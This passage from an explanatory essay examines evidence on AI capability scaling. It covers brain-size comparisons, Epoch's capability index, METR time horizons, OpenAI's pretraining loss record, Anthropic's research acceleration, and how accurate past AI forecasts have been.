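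Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans on the same problems. On physical problems, such as finding hidden food, comparing quantities and using a tool, children and chimpanzees both succeeded about 68% of the time. On social problems, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, children succeeded about 74% of the time and the apes about half as often. The children were already much better than the apes at learning from others, at an age when they had little advantage in physical reasoning.

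This fits the cultural explanation but doesn't exclude a threshold. A toddler's brain is still developing, and adults would easily have beaten the apes on the physical problems too. Humans also ran the tests, which probably helped the children on the social ones. The social skills could themselves result from a larger brain, a different brain design or both.

The two sides also disagree about what still larger brains would bring. Any number of chimpanzees working together, however fast they thought, would probably never develop science. Someone who believes in thresholds can argue that a brain three times the size of ours might likewise have abilities that no group of humans could match. Defenders of the cultural explanation can reply that the start of cumulative culture was a rare change, and that larger brains would bring new skills without causing another like it.

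The resources that brains need may also explain why evolution favoured sharing knowledge. Suppose a brain that can make $n$ discoveries needs $n^2$ units of resources. One brain that makes 100 discoveries needs 10,000 units, while 100 brains that make one each need 100 units in total, plus the resources to teach one another. If the resources needed grew only in proportion to $n$, this advantage would disappear, and a single large brain could do as well without teaching. The success of human culture is therefore weaker evidence about systems that take fewer resources to enlarge than brains do.

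Yudkowsky treats human evolution as evidence of steep returns, because a roughly threefold increase in brain size and some design changes turned an ape into an animal that could reach the Moon. The AI researcher Paul Christiano reads the case differently in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so they could be very bad at it even if a modest change would have made them much better. The relevant skills improved quickly once selection began to favour them. Christiano expects AI to advance more smoothly, because developers try to make every generation of systems useful.

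Lee and colleagues think their evidence that brain size affects intelligence is a reason to take seriously the idea that selection for intelligence enlarged the human brain. That would support part of Yudkowsky's account, but it is also compatible with Christiano's, since selection could have favoured larger brains for being better at learning from others. Deciding between the two accounts would require a human-sized brain that grew up without culture, or an ape-sized one that could fully take part in it, and neither exists. Only one species has crossed the gap, so the evidence can't show how much of the result was due to size.

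## Records of deployed AI models

Humans crossed the gap from other apes only once, but AI developers have released hundreds of language models since 2023, and testers have scored many of them on the same benchmarks. However, developers rarely change only one thing between models. A new model usually has more training compute, better training text, better algorithms and more reinforcement learning than the last, and the company often keeps the amounts secret.

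Suppose a model's score $S$ depends on its training compute $C$ and its release date $t$, which stands in for everything else that improves over time:

$$S = a\log_{10}C + bt + \text{constant}.$$

If compute grows fourfold every year, $\log_{10}C$ rises by 0.6 a year and the score rises by $0.6a + b$, where $a$ is the gain from each tenfold increase in compute and $b$ is the yearly gain from other progress. A rise of 14 points a year could then mean that $a$ is about 23 and $b$ is zero, that $a$ is 15 and $b$ is 5, or that $a$ is zero and $b$ is 14. The trend alone can't distinguish these cases, so separating them requires models whose compute and release date don't rise together.

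### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark is hard enough for the newest models and easy enough for those of 2023. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks. It assumes that a model with ability $\theta$ gets a score of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-d)}}$$

on a benchmark with difficulty $d$ and steepness $k$, and then finds the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the results together. On a benchmark with $d=140$ and $k=0.2$, for example, models with abilities of 130, 140, 150 and 160 would score 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. That benchmark says little about differences above 160, but a harder one can, and models that have taken both tests put the two on a common scale. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

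In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 scored 126 at its release in March 2023. The highest score among models released by early August 2026 was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The 90% interval for that score, 159 to 166, overlaps those of several rivals, so the order at the top is uncertain. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Among models without this training, the best score rose by 6 points a year.

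### Several sizes of one model

Some developers release a model in several sizes that share most of their training text and methods. These families are the closest thing in the public record to a scaling experiment. The last column in this table shows the gain in ECI divided by the logarithm of the increase in parameters.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | ECI | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
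| LLaMA (Meta, 2023) | 7 to 65 | 96.0 to 109.7 | 14 |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | 7 to 70 | 98.4 to 113.6 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | 8 to 70 | 115.4 to 125.5 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 to 405 | 125.5 to 129.0 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (Alibaba, 2024) | 0.5 to 7 | 87.3 to 112.7 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 7 to 32 | 112.7 to 119.2 | 10 |

In both families with two rows, a tenfold increase in parameters adds about half as much at the larger sizes as at the smaller ones, so returns look slower than logarithmic on this scale. That fits the loss experiments, in which adding parameters lowers loss only up to a limit if the amount of text stays the same. The evidence is rough, though, since the interval for the smallest Llama 3.1 model runs from 104 to 121.

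Comparisons between model families are harder to interpret. The smallest Llama 3.1 model scored slightly higher than the largest Llama 2 model, which came out a year earlier and had nearly nine times as many parameters. But Meta trained the newer model on far more text, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better methods.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Fox explains the calculation in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Researchers time human experts on tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours, then estimate how a model's chance of success depends on the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

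The second step uses an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of task length. On this curve, the odds of success on a task that takes a person time $t$ are $(h/t)^\beta$, where $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon has odds of 4 to 1 on three-hour tasks, 9 to 1 on tasks of 80 minutes and 99 to 1 on tasks of about seven minutes.

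METR found that the time a task takes a human strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR's explanation is that AI agents seem to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for a single step.

The horizons in the next table come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), except the one for Claude Opus 4.5, which comes from episode 47 of the AXRP podcast (2026).

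| Model | Released | ECI | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155 | 12 hours |

Between the first and last rows, the ECI rose by 29 points and the time horizon grew 180-fold. When the ECI rises steadily, the time horizon grows exponentially, much as the odds of winning do when an Elo rating rises steadily.

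METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR revised its tasks, the estimated doubling time for models since 2024 was about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR then put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what the existing tasks could measure.

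### Objections to the time horizon

The measurements are least reliable for the newest models. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. Its estimated horizon is 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. This 13-fold range equals about 13 months of progress at the faster doubling rate. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

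METR has since added longer tasks. In November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they are getting harder to measure. Longer tasks raise the upper limit of what the test can measure, but METR has to estimate how long some of them would take a person, which introduces another source of error.

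Another objection is that a 50% success rate is too low for practical work. METR also publishes horizons for 80% success, which are shorter. Both horizons double at the same rate if $\beta$ is the same for every model, because the 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. The rates differ only if newer models fail in a different pattern, such as by making more random mistakes on short tasks.

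The most serious objection to METR's chart is that its original tasks differ from much real work. Those tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, while real work often involves other people, unclear goals and disagreement about whether the result is any good. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people nevertheless often share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much human knowledge work. METR's own research supports the objection. A summary in METR's *Notes* reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

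In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds much shorter horizons on real work and slower growth. At 80% success, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. The finding of shorter horizons is convincing, since messy tasks are harder than tidy ones of the same length. The finding of slower growth is less certain because it covers only four months, and staff may give their agents harder work as the agents improve.

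METR's update includes tasks that need more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Performance on some kinds of task was still improving exponentially. The time horizon is therefore best read as a measure of one kind of work, and its growth rate may not apply to others.

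### The change of slope in 2024

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI tested for acceleration in four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from the programming benchmark WeirdML. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Because a flexible curve can fit old data by following the noise, Epoch AI fitted each curve to data from earlier models and checked how well it predicted the next six months. It then added one more observation and repeated the test.

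On the first three measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't determine the shape of the growth.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at conditions like these. But WeirdML covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so it could have missed a change. The measures on which progress did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among three unrelated tests would be.

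Within a few months, developers increased the compute for reinforcement learning, let models think for longer and trained them to use that thinking, so the acceleration can't be credited to larger models alone. The extra compute went into a kind of training that developers had barely used at scale before. The same compute might have produced much less improvement if spent on the older methods.

### OpenAI's loss record

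Benchmark scores reflect both pretraining and everything that comes after it. In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of pretraining alone, covering 13 models since GPT-3.5. The test set is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as held out from training.

Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was on average as uncertain about the next token as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

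OpenAI had been giving its models such problems for more than a year before it switched to that model and the breakthroughs began. Pachocki says nobody could have foreseen which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects further large changes at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. On this view, one can predict the loss but not what abilities it will bring, as one would expect if individual abilities follow a threshold model.

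The record is weaker evidence that the loss *caused* the abilities. Zvi points out that everything about the models was improving at the same time, so a correlation between loss and mathematical ability is unsurprising. After GPT-4, reinforcement learning made step-by-step reasoning far more powerful with almost no change in loss. The model at 0.76 may have needed both its better pretraining and the training that followed.

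### Why loss fell faster in 2026

METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

Steady growth in compute should instead have made the loss fall by less each year. On the refitted Chinchilla curve, if effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the loss above the floor shrinks by about 36% a year, so each year's fall is only about 64% as large as the one before. Either effective compute grew much faster in 2026, or the earlier models had fallen behind what was possible, or the chart is misleading.

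AI-assisted research could have made effective compute grow faster. OpenAI lends this some support by saying that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models, but it attributes the steeper fall mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and less to automation. The timing also fits poorly, because the models at the start of the steep stretch must have been designed in 2025 or very early 2026, when AI agents were less capable.

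A test of small-scale pretraining research also suggests that agents contributed little at that point. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already made 33 times faster. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains from two older models were noise. Human contributors had spent roughly $2,500 worth of labour on each 1%, so $10,000 of their labour would have produced about 4%. Companies' own estimates are much higher. METR (2026) cites a fourfold productivity gain reported for Mythos Preview, but urges caution because the figure is based on staff's own judgement and writing more code doesn't translate directly into more research.

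Delayed scaling seems the more likely explanation for the start of the fall. Zvi notes that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because OpenAI was getting most of its improvement from reasoning and other later training. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a noticeably lower loss, which came out a year before the steep stretch began. So OpenAI already knew how to reach a lower loss but didn't build its main models that way. Once it returned to pretraining, it could use several years of improvements in hardware and methods within a short time. If so, part of the steep stretch is a one-time catch-up, and the slope should become gentler again.

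The flat stretch could also be partly an artefact. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new method used 5% fewer tokens for the same code, each token would carry about 5% more information, and a loss of 0.904 would equal 0.86 on the old scale. An uncorrected change would have hidden real progress in 2024. The 2024 change can't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokens again.

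Ord worries more generally that the shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Training on more code, for instance, could lower the loss on a test made of code without improving other abilities as much. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on the same code with the same tokens and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the GPT-5.6 Sol base model. Microsoft has a different codebase, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from OpenAI's models having become familiar with OpenAI's own code.

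### Equal loss, different capability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-author of the 2020 scaling laws, replied to OpenAI in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not account for reinforcement learning, and Kaplan used OpenAI's models to show how much this omission matters.

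The losses and AECI scores in this table come from Kaplan's reply, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. AECI is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The last column gives Epoch AI's scores for comparison.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 143 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
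| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 138 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, probably because OpenAI built them on the same or very similar base models. Their scores still differ by 22 points on Anthropic's scale and 18 on Epoch AI's. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, reinforcement learning and longer thinking raised scores by as much as a 15- to 30-fold increase would have. Anthropic's models show the same pattern with a smaller gap. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses and AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140.

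GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four models but finished behind both reasoning models. METR's time-horizon tests similarly placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-4o and below o1. A limit on pretraining loss, which Pachocki had proposed as one way to slow development, would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

This natural experiment is useful because it nearly holds one cause fixed. It shows that loss alone doesn't determine capability, even within one company. It doesn't show that size is unimportant, since better pretraining still helped: the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 lowered the loss by 0.028 and added about 10 points without reasoning training. o1 and o3 also used more compute, for reinforcement learning and for reasoning through each question, so their advantage comes partly from a different kind of scaling.

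It also leaves out the most informative case, a version of GPT-4.5 with as much reinforcement learning as o3. If pretraining determines how much reinforcement learning can achieve, as the experiments with very small models suggested, that model might have been the best. Pachocki had conceded that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering loss. He and Kaplan disagree mainly about which measure will remain informative as models improve.

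Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations in training, and many used far less. That limit is about five times the compute used to train GPT-4. All seven Claude models in Epoch AI's data for the first seven months of 2026 score at least 152, which is 26 points above GPT-4. At 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, a fivefold increase would account for about 10 of those points. For a typical 2026 Claude model, more than half of the gain over GPT-4 must have come from better algorithms, better data and longer thinking, unless the return to raw compute is much higher than that estimate. The disclosure doesn't cover the compute Anthropic used for the experiments that led to these models, which may have grown a great deal.

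### Anthropic's pace of improvement

The AECI is also the main public evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR measured the doubling of Anthropic's pace against the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and concluded that AI's help with research probably caused most of it. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the interval for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times.

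It is harder to show that AI caused the speed-up than to show that the speed-up happened. Claude Mythos belongs to a family of models larger than Anthropic's earlier Opus models, and a one-off increase in size can look like faster progress. If the index normally rises by 14.5 points a year and a larger model adds 7 points at once, progress that year appears about 1.5 times as fast, although the underlying rate hasn't changed. AI-assisted research should instead produce a lasting increase in the yearly rate.

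With only the public models, a single jump at Mythos fits the data reasonably well. Including Anthropic's unreleased internal models makes that explanation much harder to defend and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay replotted the points and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits them well. That slope is still a substantial acceleration and lies inside METR's interval, but this fit attributes part of the improvement to a larger model.

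Outsiders can't take the analysis much further. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to know exactly how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

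Critics also object that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. That is a reason to want independent checks, though METR's conclusion was uncomfortable for Anthropic, whose chief executive was calling for slower development. A more basic limit is that the AECI covers well-specified tests, so a doubling of its slope doesn't mean research as a whole has become twice as productive.

Compute could have contributed to the faster pace through larger models, more reinforcement learning, more experiments, and more copies of Claude working on research. Only the gain from larger models is a return to the size of a single model. Separating the other contributions would require an experiment like Patel and Han's, which retrained old and new recipes on old and new text, but at the scale of current models. Anthropic could partly substitute for that experiment by publishing the compute behind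 each point on its chart, since even two models with the same release date and very different compute budgets would narrow the possible explanations.

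## What forecasters can and cannot infer

Even with hindsight, the public record doesn't show how much of Anthropic's faster progress came from larger models. Predicting what happens at sizes nobody has tried is harder. It requires a curve and reasons to think that whatever produced the curve will continue.

### Curves that agree until they matter

Suppose an error falls as $s^{-0.05}$, where $s$ is size relative to a starting point. The exponent is the one for compute in the 2020 scaling laws. Three forecasters measure the error over a thousandfold range. The first fits the true power law, the second a straight line in the logarithm of size, and the third a power law that levels off at a floor of 0.3. The three curves meet at both ends of the measured range.

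| Relative size | Power law | Straight line in log size | Power law with a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.903 | 0.885 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.805 | 0.788 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| 10 billion | 0.316 | 0.026 | 0.416 |

Within the measured range, the straight line stays within about 1.5% of the power law, and the curve with a floor stays within 1%. At ten billion times the starting size, the highest prediction is 16 times the lowest. The straight line reaches zero error at a somewhat larger size, which is impossible for text that is partly unpredictable. Careful measurements of pretraining loss can be precise enough to rule out the straight line, but benchmark scores are usually much noisier.

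Rising curves have the same problem. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. The next table compares it with an S-curve that initially grows at almost the same rate but has a ceiling of 1,000.

| Years | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years, the exponential curve and the curve with a ceiling differ by only 3%. Measurements of time horizons are too imprecise to detect that difference. For Claude Opus 4.6, the upper end of METR's interval was 13 times the lower end. Years of exponential growth in time horizons therefore show that any ceiling is well above the current level, but not whether a ceiling exists.

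### What has to stay the same

A curve fitted to one training recipe can be a good guide to larger models with the same recipe, as when OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results. But developers change their recipes, and Epoch AI found that progress sped up in 2024 just as reasoning models arrived. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* splits the ECI record by company and finds that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. On this reading, each company sped up once, rather than the whole industry speeding up twice, and Anthropic's speed-up may be large-scale reinforcement learning arriving a year later. METR, which saw evidence that outsiders can't check, mostly credits AI's help with research instead. The cause matters for forecasts because a new training method can give a single boost, while AI that speeds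 up research might go on doing so.

A trend over time also depends on steady growth in inputs. A forecaster who extended OpenAI's loss record at the start of 2026 would have expected a fall of 0.1 to take about four and a half years. At the rate Cotra and Denain measured after February, it takes less than eight months. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks the leading explanation is that OpenAI was catching up after a delay in scaling up pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The largest training runs take an estimated three or four months, so a few overlapping scale-ups could fit into the next half-year. For Anthropic, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration (cited in Naam, *The Real World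 vs the Graphs*).

Forecasting abilities also requires a stable link between loss and success on tasks. That link held for GPT-4 on short programming problems but failed for o1 and o3, which were far more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Lourie and colleagues found that the link took a simple form on only 39% of tasks.

The last step, from test tasks to real work, is the least secure. METR (2026) reports that time horizons on visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than on software and research tasks, partly because models perceive images poorly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between the price of a job and a model's chance of completing it, although price should roughly reflect the hours needed. Transformer notes that when METR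 first published its chart, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of METR's tasks.

The human completion times used in the measure are uncertain too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, not someone who already knows the project. When METR (2026) revised its test in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

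### Forecasts from compute

Forecasting models differ mainly in what they assume about returns. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assumed a threshold and estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, mostly by comparison with brains. The estimates ran from about $10^{24}$ operations, roughly what one brain performs while growing up, to about $10^{41}$ for all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. Cotra combined them with forecasts of spending, chips and algorithms to get a median date of about 2050, then moved it to about 2040 two years later. Google's PaLM, released in 2022, used more training compute than the lowest estimate and had no such effect. Because the estimates spanned 17 orders of magnitude, the median date depended heavily on how much weight Cotra gave each one.

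The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, also estimates a required amount of effective compute, but bases it on recent AI systems instead of brains. Its milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model assumed that AI reaches this milestone at some time horizon and calculated the effective compute needed to produce that horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two "huge weaknesses" of this method. Nobody knows which time horizon is long enough, or whether any finite one is. People also disagree strongly about whether the horizon grows faster than exponentially as effective compute increases.

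A small disagreement about that curvature has large effects. Suppose the time horizon is 16 hours and the next doubling takes four months. Seven doublings would bring it to about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work.

| Each doubling takes | Time to reach a work-year |
|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 38 months |
| The same time | 28 months |
| 10% less time | 21 months |
| 20% less time | 16 months |

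A 13-fold error in the time horizon equals 3.7 doublings, so the newest measurements can hardly distinguish between these rows. Lifland and colleagues now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how quickly the uplift minus one doubles. If engineers worked 1.5 times as fast with AI and the excess of 0.5 doubled every six months, they would work five times as fast after 18 months. Uplift is closer than a test score to what is being forecast, but using it replaces one uncertain threshold with another, and companies mostly estimate it by asking their staff. The third method, which uses revenue, has the problems of economic value as a measure of capability.

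Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume a power law instead. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve only through experiments, which also need compute. After a short adjustment this gives

$$g_Y = \eta\,(1+r)\,g_C.$$

- $g_Y$ is the growth rate of the time horizon.
- $g_C$ is the growth rate of all the compute used for research and training.
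- $\eta$ is the percentage increase in the time horizon from 1% more training compute, with algorithms held fixed.
- $r$ is the return to research effort, here measured in compute for experiments.

The paper estimates $\eta$ at 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon only 2.8 times as long if nothing else improves. It takes an $r$ of about 0.95 from an earlier study of OpenAI, which makes $\eta(1+r)$ 0.89. With that value, if compute grows fourfold a year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, as METR originally found. If compute only doubles each year, the doubling time is about 14 months.

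Whitfill and colleagues use OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. They forecast that models will complete one-month tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 without the slowdown. For 80% success, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period.

The power law was tested on different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope in $\log$ horizon against $\log$ compute explained 91% of the variation within families, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model's training divided compute between parameters and text. But the largest models fell somewhat below the line. When the forecast includes that bend, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven. Two families are too few to establish whether the bend is real, so forecasters can't tell which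 delay to expect.

The model also assumes that more researchers, human or AI, can't speed up algorithmic progress without more compute, which rules out a software-driven intelligence explosion. If the model included human researchers, halving compute growth would still cut time-horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. Abundant AI researchers could change the result much more, for the reasons covered in the debate over compute bottlenecks. METR's revised data raise another difficulty for the model, because time horizons have grown about twice as fast since 2024. Unless compute growth also doubled, the two growth rates haven't stayed proportional.

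### What ten times the compute buys

Forecasters still have to convert a forecast of effective compute into a forecast of ability. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt attempts this conversion, measuring ability in standard deviations (SDs) among people in a profession. Someone one SD above the median is better than 84% of them.

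| Evidence | SDs per tenfold increase |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | about 1 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and maths contests | about 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero during training | 2 to 4 |
| Brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |

The exam figure comes from comparing GPT-4's percentiles with GPT-3.5's. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 SDs on the reading and maths sections of the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP Calculus. The average gain was 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt estimates that the two models differ 10- to 30-fold in effective compute, which implies a gain of about 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase.

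Between hours 15 and 40 of one AlphaGo Zero run, the program went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best. That is a gain of about 1.9 SDs for 2.7 times the compute, or more than 4 SDs per tenfold increase. Greenblatt lowers the figure because progress within one run can look misleadingly fast, and because the return might be closer to 1 SD without search during play. The brain estimate extrapolates a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ to sizes far beyond any human brain. Pietschnig and colleagues found a somewhat lower correlation of 0.24.

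Depending on the row, the tenfold increase is in effective training compute, reinforcement learning compute, hours of self-play or brain volume. Greenblatt gives most weight to language models and settles on about 1.2 SDs, "with huge error bars". Each tenfold increase also brings three times as many copies running 1.25 times as fast.

Greenblatt's median guess is that AI research would gain six orders of magnitude in effective compute in the first year after full automation, which would add 7.2 standard deviations (SDs) of capability. AIs that started slightly below the best humans would end the year about 6 SDs above them, or about 11 SDs above the median member of a profession of two million.

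Greenblatt also tries a second scale, on which each tenfold increase makes a model's rank 20 times better, for example moving it from 200th to 10th. The two scales give broadly similar results within the human range. After six tenfold increases, the ranking scale puts the AIs at about the level of the best person from a million Earths, while on the SD scale it would take about $3\times10^{21}$ Earths to find their equal. The choice of scale therefore affects forecasts of ability in the same way that the choice of curve affected forecasts of error in the opening example. Greenblatt prefers SDs because the best Go programs seem too strong for the ranking scale, but expects human variation to extend only to 7 to 9 SDs. The exam and contest results support a gain of roughly one SD per tenfold increase for models within the human range, but almost all the evidence beyond the best humans comes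 from Go.

### How forecasts have turned out

In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best scores a year later on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition problems. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In both cases, the forecasters badly underestimated progress.

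Forecasters of AI agents made the opposite mistake in 2025 and predicted too much progress. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's results for GPT-5, and commenters compared them with *AI 2027*. Progress on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, was about half as fast as *AI 2027* had forecast, and its forecast for the 80% time horizon looked very unlikely to come true. By 2026 forecasts were too low again. Zvi reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

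| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score, mid-2022 | 13% | 50% |
| Best MMLU score, mid-2022 | 57% | 68% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
| SWE-bench, August 2025 | 85% | 75% |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | 25 minutes in August 2025, 4 hours in early 2026 |
| Speed-up of AI research in 2026 | 1.15 to 1.3 times | About 2 times at Anthropic, by METR's estimate |

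Judgments about a forecast can change within months. One commenter took GPT-5's 25 minutes in the time-horizon row as strong evidence against faster-than-exponential growth, but Claude Mythos Preview reached the forecast level a few months later. That doesn't confirm the forecast's curve, because several other curves pass through the same point. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) had also thought an eight-hour horizon plausible by August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt then concluded that progress was only about 50% faster than before.

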